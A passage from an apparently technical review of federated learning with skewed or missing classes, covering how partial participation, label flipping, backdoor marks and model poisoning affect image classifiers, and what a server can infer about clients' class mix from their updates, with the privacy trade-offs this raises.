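Qian and colleagues are more optimistic. They divided the ten clothing classes of Fashion-MNIST among four devices with no overlap, so two devices had two classes each and two had three. The server first trained a starting model to 15% accuracy on 400 images. The devices then trained on successive batches of 400 images, and the study varied the number of passes over each batch and how often the server averaged. More passes improved the averaged model in the range tested. With 45 passes per batch, accuracy was highest when the server averaged after every batch and fell when it averaged less often. Qian and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to such data if local training and communication are well chosen.

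The experiment supports the claim that these choices matter. The averaged model recognised most of the classes, whereas each device's own model recognised only the two or three it had trained on. But the study didn't train a model on the same images in one place, so it can't show that averaging preserved the accuracy of pooled training. It reports few accuracies for the averaged model. One is 47%, without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values. With batch normalization, accuracy was only 20%, because each device had tuned the rescaling to its own classes.

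The averaged model also had difficulty with coats and shirts. One device held all the images of both, so it had the examples needed to tell them apart, and Qian and colleagues suggest that averaging with the other models blurred the small differences between them. *Flashback* calls this kind of loss aggregation forgetting, meaning that the averaged model recognises a class less well than a client's model did after local training. Clients also forget during local training, and *Flashback* found that reducing only one of the two kinds of forgetting was not enough.

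### When the holders of a class are absent

A server that trains on phones usually receives updates from only a small fraction of them in each round. *FedAdaVR* (2026) therefore distinguishes the error caused by this partial participation from the errors caused by drift and by computing gradients on small batches. Partial participation can harm a class even if every client takes only one step.

If the server samples three of the four clients at random, C's bias gradient is zero in rounds that include the client with C and 1/3 in rounds that do not. On average, three rounds in four include that client, so the mean gradient is 1/12, the same as with full participation. Random sampling therefore leaves the expected step unchanged but makes individual steps uneven. C's score falls in some rounds and recovers in others, so the model may recognise C poorly if training stops after several rounds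 without that client.

The fewer clients hold a class, the more often it is absent from a round. If the server samples ten of 100 clients, a class with 20 holders is absent from about 10% of rounds, one with ten holders from 33%, one with two from 81% and one with a single holder from 90%. In every round, other clients push the last-layer weights for such a class away, but updates that pull them back are rare. When a class's only holder takes part, its many local steps start from a model that may have lost the class, and the server averages the result with nine updates that push the other way.

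Lee and colleagues observed the resulting swings on CIFAR-10. They sampled ten of 100 clients per round, had each make five passes over its data, and compared the global model's accuracy on each class from one round to the next. The model predicted all classes about equally well in every round when the data was IID, but its accuracy on individual classes varied sharply between rounds when the concentration parameter was 0.1.

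Overall accuracy can hide such swings, since one class may improve while another declines. *Flashback* proposes a measure that counts only the losses:

$$\mathcal F_t=-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\bigl(0,\;A_t^c-A_{t-1}^c\bigr),$$

where $A_t^c$ is the global model's accuracy on class $c$ after round $t$ and $C$ is the number of classes. If one of ten classes loses 40 percentage points and another gains 40, accuracy on a balanced test set stays the same, but $\mathcal F_t$ is 4 points.

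*Is Shapley Value fair?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls clients that hold all or most of the examples of a class Mavericks. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Yang, Jarin and colleagues, 2024) tests how much such clients contribute. In one test, MNIST was divided among 50 clients, two of which each held all the examples of one digit. Five clients were sampled in each of 100 rounds, so each Maverick would take part about ten times on average. Federated averaging reached similar accuracy with and without the two Mavericks. In a smaller test, where all five clients took part in every round, the single Maverick did raise accuracy. However, Mavericks also made up a larger share of the clients in the smaller test (one of five, compared with two of 50), so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

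Real participation isn't random either, because some phones are available more often than others. *FedeRage* points out that federated averaging then fits the frequently available clients best. If the clients that hold a class are rarely available, that class has too little weight even on average over many rounds. MIFA, an earlier method that *FedAdaVR* describes, has the server store each client's latest update and reuse it when that client is absent. In the example, this would keep the pull on C in every round, but the stored update comes from an older version of the model and becomes less accurate as training continues.

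Leaving out clients with incomplete data would make participation more uneven. Tsai and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 90 with all ten classes and ten with only two, four or seven. Accuracy was higher when the server sampled from all 100 than when it excluded the ten incomplete ones, although training took more rounds to converge. This is good evidence that incomplete data are worth using, but part of the gain may come from having more data. When the excluded clients instead had systematically wrong labels, leaving them out raised accuracy.

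### When nobody holds the class

If every client lacks a class, no way of combining their updates can make up for it. Every update lowers the class's bias, and so does any average or median of the updates, since it lies between the smallest and the largest. A server could raise the class's score by hand, but the updates contain no information about which images should receive the higher score.

A client that holds most of a class's data can also leave during training. In *MPT*, Jang, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that train a shared model while they charge. One car had 98% of the truck images and left after round 15 of 100. In a preliminary test in which only 0.4% of the truck images remained, the model's F1 score for trucks (which combines recall with the share of "truck" predictions that are correct) fell below the level it reached when the car stayed. Overall accuracy kept rising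 because the model continued to improve on the other classes.

The study assigned each image to the class with the closest average feature vector. The server could keep the average for trucks after the car left, but the remaining clients kept changing the layers that compute the features, so the stored average gradually stopped matching new truck images. With 2% of the truck images remaining, the stored average gave an F1 score of 0.21 at the end of training. An average recomputed from truck test images, which a real server would not have, gave 0.51.

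The proposed method, MPT, also reached 0.51. When the car leaves, MPT records where the average for trucks lies relative to the averages for the other classes, then uses that relation to update the truck average as the features change. This is possible only because the server collected the truck average while the car was still taking part, so MPT has no position to record for a class that no client ever had.

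### How much skew costs

In their 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues rank label skew as a medium influence on how fast and how well federated models learn. They rank three other factors higher: how distinct the classes look, how much images vary within a class, and whether the clients are a few reliable organisations or many phones. Tsai and colleagues' results fit this ranking. On MNIST, whose digits are easy to tell apart, label skew had little effect until each client had only one class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell steadily as skew increased.

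Most results in the review come from different networks and training methods, so they are hard to compare. One group of entries uses the same network, ResNet50, and the same participation, 40 of 200 clients per round. It covers CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200:

| Data at each client | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One or two classes | 18.5% | 4.3% |
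| Three to five classes | 34.4% | 11.7% |
| Dirichlet, parameter about 0.1 to 0.3 | 61.2% | 43.1% |
| Dirichlet, parameter about 0.3 to 1 | 66.3% | 44.3% |

Accuracy drops far more when clients have only a few classes than it does between the two Dirichlet settings. An experiment that uses only moderate Dirichlet skew can therefore greatly understate how much missing classes reduce accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that a larger network, ViT-B/16, reached 75% to 77% on CIFAR-100 with a parameter of about 0.1 to 0.3, and they conclude that advanced networks are resilient to skew. ViT-B/16 may just be a better classifier, since the review gives no matching result for it on IID data.

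Ukaye and colleagues found that the problem persists with a modern network. They took a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a large general image collection and trained it on the six-client skin-image dataset, in which two clients have no actinic keratoses. Balanced accuracy was 61.3% when all clients were weighted equally and 70.2% when the weights took account of which classes each client had learned.

To estimate those weights, the server adjusts a random image until a client's model gives it the highest possible score for a given class, and repeats this for every client and class. A high final score suggests that the client has many examples of the class. The server then calculates each client's share of the scores for each class, and uses the client's average share across classes as its weight. It does this only in the first 5% of rounds and keeps the weights fixed afterwards.

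Changing the weights helped most when few clients held a class. In a CIFAR-10 test with five clients, where rare classes were concentrated at one or more clients, equal weights gave a balanced accuracy of 64.8% but only 40.0% on the rare classes. The new weights raised these figures to 68.6% and 61.2%. Ukaye and colleagues had each client make only one pass over its data per round to limit drift, so the low accuracy on rare classes was partly a result of the equal weights. The method assumes that clients are honest, and giving unusual clients more weight could also help an attacker.

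Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, measured how skew affects both differences in accuracy between classes and resistance to attack. They trained models with ten clients, each making two passes over its data per round, and increased the skew by reducing the concentration parameter from 1 to 0.25. They measured unfairness as the gap between the model's highest and lowest class accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.0%, but the gap grew from 24 to 46 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3% and the gap grew from 29 to 43 points. The gaps at 0.25 varied widely across the five runs, so their exact size is uncertain.

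For the attack, one client added a small plus sign to its 1,000 images and labelled them all as a single target class. The paper calls this model poisoning, but by this report's definitions it is data poisoning. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of marked test images that the global model assigned to the target class rose from 64% at a parameter of 1 to 77% at 0.25. On CIFAR-10, it was already 90% at 1 and rose only to 91%. The attacker's data stayed the same, so the change came from the other clients' data. When honest clients' updates agree less with one another, they may do less to counteract the attacker's.

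Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu then added a defence in which the server checks whether each client's update raises or lowers each parameter. If too few clients agree on the direction, the server moves that parameter in the opposite direction to the average. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the attack's success rate to below 4% at every level of skew. On CIFAR-10 at 0.25, the attack still succeeded on 30% of marked images on average, and overall accuracy fell from 71.8% to 57.1%. The gap between the best and worst class rose from 57 to 90 points, so accuracy on the worst class was at most about 10%. A likely reason is that too few clients had examples of some classes for their updates to reach the required agreement.

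## What poisoned samples do to the update and the shared model

If a client has no examples of a class, its update doesn't move that class's weights toward recognizing it. If the client has examples of the class under a wrong label, its update moves the wrong class's weights toward those examples instead. How much of this error reaches the global model depends, again, on the other clients' data.

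### The gradient of a flipped label

A client has 100 examples each of classes A, B and C, and the global model gives every class a probability of 1/3 on every image. With correct labels, all three bias gradients are zero because each class's average probability equals its share of the data. If someone relabels every C as B, the client trains as prescribed on what look like 100 examples of A and 200 of B, and the bias gradients become 0 for A, −1/3 for B and +1/3 for C. An honest client with 100 examples of A, 200 of B and none of C would have the same bias gradients.

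The weights do change differently, because the poisoned client has images of C. With the correct label, an image of C has the factor $p_{i,B}$ in the gradient for $w_B$ and $p_{i,C}-1$ in the gradient for $w_C$. With the flipped label, the factors are $p_{i,B}-1$ and $p_{i,C}$. If $F$ is the set of flipped examples, the flips change the two gradients by

$$\text{for } w_B:\; -\frac1N\sum_{i\in F}h_i,\qquad \text{for } w_C:\; +\frac1N\sum_{i\in F}h_i .$$

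The probabilities cancel, so a flipped label adds the same error to the last layer however well the model classifies the image. Gradient descent moves $w_B$ towards the features of C images and $w_C$ away from them. The gradient for $w_A$ is the same as with correct labels, but later steps can affect A indirectly through the shared layers.

The error grows relative to the rest of the update as training goes on. Once the model is well trained, correctly labelled images have factors close to zero, but an image of C labelled B has a factor close to +1 for C and close to −1 for B. Late in training, a poisoned client's update can therefore consist mostly of the error.

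One wrong label can also have only a limited effect on the update, because every factor lies between −1 and 1. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves for softmax regression that a label-poisoned client's gradient can be only a limited distance from the honest clients' average gradient. The paper's example of label poisoning is a large organisation's email system in which some users mark spam as "non-spam". The limit does not apply to an attacker who alters the update directly.

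### Dilution by averaging

Suppose ten clients each have 100 examples of every class, and one of them has labelled all its Cs as B. If every client takes one full gradient step, the average bias gradients are 0 for A, −1/30 for B and +1/30 for C. Averaging makes the error ten times smaller but doesn't cancel it, because the nine honest gradients are zero. The error would cancel only if other clients' gradients pointed the opposite way, as would happen if one of them had labelled all its Bs as C.

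The honest clients' updates counteract the error only after it has changed the shared model. The biases stop changing when the model's average predicted probabilities match the label frequencies in the pooled data, which are 36.7% B and 30% C instead of a third each.

A lower probability for C doesn't always change the model's answer. Suppose an image can only be B or C, and a model trained on clean data gives C the probability $p$. If a random share $q$ of all C labels in the pooled data is flipped to B, the best-fitting model gives C the probability $(1-q)p$ instead. It still answers C only if

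$$(1-q)\,p>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2(1-q)} .$$

With 10% of the C labels flipped, the only images the model stops labeling C are those it had given less than a 56% probability of being C. With 30% flipped, that threshold rises to 71%, and with half flipped, the model never answers C. Recall should therefore fall slowly at first and then steeply. The drop depends on the share of the source class's labels that are wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of poisoned clients.

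Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, provide a clear test of this. They took an image classifier that was already 97.5% accurate on ten kinds of simple drawing and had ten clients with non-IID data continue training its last layer for 50 rounds. Poisoned clients labelled all their circles "donut":

| Poisoned clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
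|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

The five poisoned clients had half the weight in the average but few of the circles, and their flipped labels had no measurable effect. In the run with three poisoned clients, they held most of the circles and did harm the model. By the threshold calculation, relabelling 64.3% of the circles should eventually make the model misclassify nearly all circles. The model started out recognising circles almost perfectly, and its misclassification rate was still rising when training stopped. The starting model had also been trained on 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made it less likely to misclassify them later.

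Missing classes can make label flipping much more effective. When most clients lack a class, the few that have it supply all its labels. In the HAM10000 skin image dataset, 295 of the 327 images of actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease come from a practice in Queensland. If each of the dataset's four sources were a client and that practice mislabelled its images of this class, it would corrupt 90% of the class's labels while holding less than a quarter of the dataset. The other three clients could do little to correct the error, since two of them have no examples of the class.

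### How recall falls

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, carried out an early set of experiments on label flipping. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 clients, so the data were IID. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each made one pass over its data, and the server averaged the results. Poisoned clients relabelled all their examples of one class as another. The table gives the resulting loss of recall for the source class, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

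| Poisoned clients | Dog to cat | Trouser to dress | Shirt to T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

With IID data, the share of poisoned clients is about the same as the share of flipped labels, so the results can be compared with the threshold calculation. Recall falls slowly and then steeply, as the calculation predicts, but it does so at a lower share of poisoned clients. The model stopped recognising dogs altogether when 40% of clients were poisoned, although most dog labels were still correct. Sampling probably contributed, because with 20 poisoned clients among 50, a random draw of five contains a poisoned majority in about 31% of rounds. The clients also took many local steps, which the calculation ignores.

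With 40% poisoned clients, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, even though recall for dogs fell to zero. Part of the loss was offset because a model that answers "cat" more often also recognises more cats. With 10% poisoned clients, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs and rose by 3.0 for cats, while the changes in the other eight classes added up to 0.2 points. This is consistent with the gradient, in which flipping a label directly changes only the weights of the source and target classes.

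It is harder to predict which pairs of classes are most vulnerable. Tolpegin and colleagues found that flipping aeroplanes to birds usually did more harm than flipping dogs to cats, although without poisoning the model mistook only 16 test aeroplanes for birds and 200 test dogs for cats. Flipping first affects images the model is unsure about, so one might expect the opposite result. One possible reason is that the clean model recognised more of the aeroplanes than the dogs, so there were more correct predictions to lose.

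The timing of the poisoning made a large difference. When poisoned clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall fell during those rounds but soon recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained without poisoning. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. Recovery is possible because, once the model misclassifies C images, the gradient term $p_{i,C}-1$ is close to −1 for every correctly labelled one, so honest clients make large corrections to C's weights.

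When poisoning began after round 75, recall swung widely from round to round. If a round had three or four more poisoned clients than the one before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when they left. The quality of the final model therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last round:

| Flipped classes | Recall with a poisoned client in the last round | Recall without one |
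|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Car to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

A server could avoid some of this damage by training for a few more rounds with clients it trusts, if those clients have examples of the source class. Every honest client had them in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments. With severe label skew, several rounds could pass before a client with correct examples took part.

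### Altered images and backdoors

Data poisoning can also alter an image while keeping its correct label. The factors in the gradient then have the same form as before, but they multiply the features of the altered image, so the class's weight vector moves towards features that real images of the class may not have. If the altered image's features resemble those of another class, the effect is similar to that of a flipped label. If the alterations are random noise, their effects on different images partly average out.

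A backdoor usually combines an altered image with a wrong label. Suppose a small mark shifts an image's features from $h_i$ to roughly $h_i+v$, where $v$ is the part due to the mark, and the image has the target label $t$. A gradient step then adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,(1-p_{i,t})\,(h_i+v)$$

to $w_t$. The $h_i$ part makes ordinary images of the same kind look more like the target class, and correctly labelled images at this and other clients push back against it. The $v$ part raises the score of $t$ whenever the mark is present. If honest clients have no marked images, little in their data pushes back against $v$. Averaging slows the growth of the backdoor, but honest training doesn't correct it in the way that it corrects a flipped label.

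Perifanis and Pavlidis tested label flipping and a backdoor attack on the same ten clients. For the backdoor, each poisoned client added a white mark to a fifth of its images and labelled them "donut". Without an attack, the model classified 0.4% of marked test drawings as donuts. The rate rose to 21.9% with three poisoned clients, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with all ten. By contrast, label flipping by the same five clients had no effect.

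Accuracy on unmarked drawings fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, so neither overall accuracy nor class recall would have revealed the backdoor. All these success rates were still rising after 50 rounds. They might also have been higher if the clients had trained the whole network, because the earlier layers were fixed in these experiments and could not learn to detect the mark. The single poisoned client in Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu's experiments trained the whole network and achieved higher success rates, but it also marked all its images.

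If the trigger is a natural feature, such as a particular background, some honest clients may have correctly labelled images that contain it, and training on those images counteracts the attacker's update. A rare feature helps the attacker, as a rare class does, because few clients have correctly labelled examples of it.

### Corrupting data and altering updates

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the gradients that the client's own images can produce. Changing the images as well makes more gradients possible, and model poisoning lets the attacker send any update.

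Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, measured how much this freedom is worth. They used 100 clients, of which 20 were compromised. For label flipping, the compromised clients changed the label of every example. For model poisoning, they sent altered models intended to move the global model in the wrong direction. The server combined the results with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The error rates were:

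| Data | No attack | Label flipping | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6% | 7% | 14% to 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 10% | 12% | 26% to 28% |
| Bowel cancer tissue | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Breast cancer measurements | 2% | 5% | 14% to 15% |

The lower figures for model poisoning are for an attacker who knows only the compromised clients' data, and the higher ones are for an attacker who knows every client's data. Model poisoning was worse in every row, which supports the conjecture in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that data poisoning is strictly weaker. But label flipping more than doubled the error rate on tissue images, so results on digits can understate the harm it does.

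The gap between data poisoning and model poisoning was even larger when the server used plain averaging. Fang and colleagues tested this with 6,000 MNIST images and a simpler classifier that had an error rate of 10%. The best data poisoning they tried raised the error rate to 15%, while model poisoning raised it to between 54% and 69%.

A more recent paper, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), finds a smaller gap between label flipping and model poisoning. It assumes an attacker who sees the model and its gradients and chooses which labels to flip in every round. Under two robust aggregation rules, this attacker did nearly as much damage as Little is Enough, an established model-poisoning attack. The comparison somewhat favors label flipping because it matches the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious clients. An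 attacker who flips only some of the labels it can access needs access to a larger share of the data than it flips.

### The dispute over scale

Most poisoning experiments assume that an attacker controls a sizeable share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's keyboard app, for example, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The paper suggests a realistic ceiling of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning. For model poisoning it suggests 0.01%, because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it.

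Within these limits, the attacks, all untargeted, did little damage. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of 1,000 clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3%. For handwritten characters, the paper reports the loss as 2 percentage points in one place and about 5 in another.

In the CIFAR-10 test, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave 50,000 poisoned images to a single client, which made up 0.1% of the clients. That was as many images as all the honest clients had together, while the average client had 50. With two passes over its data in batches of eight, the poisoned client took about 12,500 local steps per round, compared with about 12 for a typical client. The extra steps let its update grow very large despite the limit on each step.

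The loss was still only 1.5 points, mainly because the server picked 25 of the 1,000 clients per round, so the poisoned client took part in about one round in 40. In a larger system, poisoned clients would take part in more rounds but make up a similarly small part of the average. If 0.1% of all phones are poisoned and the server picks 1,000 per round, about 63% of rounds include at least one poisoned phone, but each poisoned phone sends only one of the 1,000 updates.

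A client with far more data than the others is also easy to guard against. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average size a realistic upper limit for a poisoned client's dataset. They found negligible damage at that size, even when 10% of clients were compromised, and conclude that capping the size of each client's dataset is a simple and effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. The training program on the device could enforce the cap, because a data poisoner corrupts only the examples, not the program.

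The cap matters even more when the server weights clients by their number of examples, as federated averaging does. If 24 clients have 50 images each and one poisoned client has 50,000, the poisoned client gets almost 98% of the weight. The formulas in the paper suggest that its server weighted all selected clients equally, which would have limited that client to 4% of the weight.

The paper's measure of damage also makes the damage look smaller. It compares the highest accuracy reached in any round under attack with the highest reached without the attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that the harm is concentrated in rounds with poisoned clients and soon fades, so the best round is likely to be one without them. A server can choose that round only if it has suitable test data. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. A fall of 1.5 points may be harmless if it is spread over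 ten classes, but it could also mean a 15-point loss of recall in one of them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in federated learning among institutions, even with plain averaging. They assumed that a small percentage of the people who supply data to the institutions, such as bank customers or patients, are malicious, and that these people are either spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. In the paper's example of 50 institutions, all the malicious contributors could be at one institution, and the other 49 would dilute its update.

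This is reassuring for a large group in which a few patients submit false data. It applies less to a group of five hospitals in which one has mislabelled a whole class, because that hospital might have a fifth of the weight and most of the examples of that class. In Perifanis and Pavlidis' experiment, the three clients that harmed the recognition of circles had 34% of all the training data but 64% of the circles.

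El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi reach a more worrying conclusion. They report that flipping 5% of the labels can substantially reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and that well-chosen flips do more damage than the same number of random ones. They give the accuracies only in graphs. Their assumptions differ from those of Shejwalkar and colleagues in almost every respect:

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
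|---|---|---|
| Extent of poisoning | One client in 1,000 | 5% or more of the labels in every round |
| What the attacker knows | Data on the compromised client, but not the model's current parameters | The current model and gradients |
| When the attacker picks labels | Once, before training | Again in every round |
| Clients' data | Moderate label skew | IID |
| Model | Nine-layer image network | Logistic regression or a two-layer network |

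The two results are therefore compatible. The single client in the CIFAR-10 test supplied half of the system's training images, but its share of the average over all of training was only about 0.1%. The 5% of labels in the other experiment had their full weight in every round, and the attacker had picked them for their effect. Someone who mislabels a dataset before training can't adapt the labels to the current model in this way. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the current model could train a substitute, but they expect this would make the attack less effective.

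The remaining disagreement is about how many clients one attacker can reach. The ceiling of 0.1% makes sense if someone has to corrupt phones one by one, but less so if many clients get their labels from the same source. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi mention compromised labelling tools, an employee at a data provider and groups of paid online labellers. If several hospitals buy the same labelling software, a single fault or attack could affect all of them, and there might be no honest majority to dilute its effect.

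### A few heavily poisoned clients or many lightly poisoned ones

If every client takes one full gradient step and the server weights clients by their number of examples, each wrong label has the same effect on the update no matter which client holds it. Real systems differ from this setup in several ways, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether poison does more harm when it is concentrated in a few clients or spread across many.

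When clients have equal weight, poisoned examples do more damage if they are spread across many clients. In the test with 6,000 MNIST images, Fang and colleagues created 240 poisoned examples and either gave them all to one client or distributed them at random among the 20 compromised clients. The error rate rose from 10% to 11% in the first case and to 15% in the second. When they trained a model on all the data in one place, it rose to 16%.

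These results closely match the weights. Each of the 100 clients had about 60 honest images. Adding all 240 poisoned examples to one client made its data 80% poisoned, but that client had only 1% of the weight, so the poison made up 0.8% of the average. Spread over 20 clients, the same examples made up a sixth of each of those clients' data and 3.3% of the average, close to their 3.8% share of the pooled data. Weighting clients equally can therefore protect against a single client with a lot of bad data, but it gives little protection when the same data are spread over many clients.

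Many local steps can also change the outcome, and whether they help or hurt seems to depend on the model. In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) divided MNIST at random among 10 or 100 clients with equal amounts of data and trained seven kinds of model for ten rounds. They varied both the share of poisoned clients and the share of labels that each one flipped. 8% of all labels are wrong whether 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels or 20% of clients flip 40%.

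Flipping more labels on fewer clients damaged logistic regression more than flipping fewer labels on more clients. The reverse was true for a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, and less strongly for a convolutional network. The evidence for these differences is weak because Bhatnagar and colleagues measured only overall accuracy and, for each model, compared the two kinds of attack in whichever of the 10-client and 100-client experiments gave the smoother graph.

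El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found a pattern like that of the multilayer perceptron when an attacker can choose which labels to flip. At the same total number of flips, access to more of the data often did more damage than permission to flip a larger share of a smaller set. They show this most clearly for a model that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart. They attribute it to the larger set containing more examples whose labels are especially harmful to change. The attacker has to pick out those examples to benefit, so the advantage would not apply to a careless clerk or a faulty labelling program that mislabels examples without regard to their effect on the model.

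## What the server can read from model updates

Someone who holds a client's training images can look for these faults directly, by counting the examples of each class and asking a second doctor to check the labels. A federated server never has the images. It sees either each client's update or, under secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates in a round. Each step away from the raw data rules out some checks:

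| Question | Raw data | Individual updates | Only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this label correct? | Yes | No | No |
| Which classes does this client have? | Yes | Estimate | No |
| Does this client's update differ from the others? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How well does this client's model recognise a class? | Yes | With test data | No |
| How well does the global model recognise a class? | Yes | With test data | With test data |

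A server that receives each client's update separately cannot compare labels with their images, but it can rebuild each client's model by adding the update to the global model, then test that model or compare it with the others. If the server receives only the sum of the updates, it has no individual client's update or model to examine.

### Reading labels from the last layer

For a single example, the bias gradient is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class, so anyone who sees the gradient can identify the label. *EC-LDA* (2025) traces this method to a 2020 paper. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) argues that such methods work only on the gradient of a single example, which real clients do not send.

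For a whole dataset, a negative bias gradient still proves that the client has the class, but a positive one can occur whether or not the client has it. In the earlier example, the client with 100 A, 200 B and no C had a gradient of 0.33 for C. If it had also had ten examples of C, the gradient would still have been 0.30.

The weights are more informative. *Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) uses the fact that training only ever pushes a missing class's score down. If the features can't be negative, no local step raises any of that class's last-layer weights, so the method declares a class missing if none of its weights rose. This still works after many steps, unless the client uses something like weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so raises negative ones.

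Dai and colleagues tested this on five image datasets, including HAM10000, with seven or ten clients. Some clients had every class, and others lacked as many as nine of ten. The method correctly identified every missing class from a single update. A server could probably use it to discover that the Viennese monitoring clinic has no actinic keratoses.

The paper's proof rules out only one of two possible detection errors, though the paper presents the detection as formally proved. The proof shows that a missing class never raises its own weights, but not that a scarce class always does, so the method could report a scarce class as missing. The scarcest class in the main tests made up 1% of a client's data, and a class with only a few examples among thousands would be a harder test.

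Decaf also estimates how common the remaining classes are. The server trains the global model on a few of its own images from each class and records how the last layer changes. It then finds the mixture of these changes that best matches the client's update. Two images per class worked about as well as thirty. The estimates were most accurate around the third round and got worse as the model converged, because a well-trained model changes less when trained on a client's data.

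In Dai and colleagues' results, the error for a single class sometimes exceeds five percentage points even when no class is missing, although they say it stays below that. For one CIFAR-10 client with all ten classes, the method estimated a class's share of the data at 16% when it was 24%. Errors grew when classes were missing. For a Fashion-MNIST client with only three classes, the method estimated one class's share at 25% when it was 8%.

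*Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gets a closer estimate of a client's mixture of classes by tracking how its model performs over many rounds. The server first estimates the size of the client's dataset from the size of its gradients. It then simulates many clients with about that much data but different mixtures of classes, and records how accurately each simulated model recognises each class after every round. The server trains a second network to predict the mixture from these records, then applies it to the real client.

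On skewed data, the errors for all classes added up to between 0.06 and 0.11. The largest improvement over Decaf was on a seven-class dataset of facial expressions, where the total error fell from 0.41 to 0.10 at a concentration parameter of 0.5, or from about six percentage points per class to about 1.4. On nearly balanced data, Decaf was slightly more accurate on two of three datasets. The experiment used 900 simulated clients for training and 300 for testing, all built in similar ways, so the method may do worse on a real hospital whose data differ from anything the server simulated.

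Both methods need individual updates and some labelled examples of every class. *Fed-Listing* (2026), which infers class shares for networks trained on graphs, also assumes the server has data distributed much like the clients' own.

A more basic limitation for finding faulty data is that these methods estimate the labels the client used. If a client labels every C as B, none of its examples has the label C, and C's weights never rise. Decaf would then report C as missing, as it would for an honest client that never collected any examples of C.

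### The conflict with privacy

A hospital or company may consider its class composition confidential. Dai and colleagues give as examples a shop's mix of products and the fraction of cancer patients in a dataset. Ma, Gao and colleagues suggest that someone who learned how common a disease was could stockpile the medicine and manipulate its price. The drug companies described earlier would never show one another their lists of adverse reactions, and checking for missing classes would give the server the kind of information they want to keep private.

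Individual updates can even expose the training images. Wei and colleagues describe how an attacker starts with an arbitrary image, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the client's. This is easier when a batch contains only one or two classes. With faces or digits, attackers have reconstructed all 16 images in such a batch. Label skew can therefore make a client's data less private as well as less useful. A server could check the labels of images it reconstructed, but the clients would lose their privacy, which is the main benefit of federated learning.

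One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the updates to limit how much any one example can affect what others see. A parameter called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means more noise. In Dai and colleagues' tests, even the weakest noise made Decaf unreliable for clients with missing classes, but it also reduced the global model's accuracy from 98.8% to 93.1%. The strongest noise reduced it to 58.9%.

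The other method is harder to stop with noise. When Ma, Gao and colleagues lowered epsilon from 5 to 1, the total error of their estimates rose from about 0.15 to about 0.25, while the accuracy of the model being trained fell from 86% to 50%. Enough noise to hide a client's classes could therefore make the model too inaccurate to be useful.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update without adding lasting noise to the result. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol designed for phones that learn to predict the next word in a message. In common networks for this task, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so a user's update can reveal which words they typed. With secure aggregation, the server can tell that at least one user typed the word,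 but not who.

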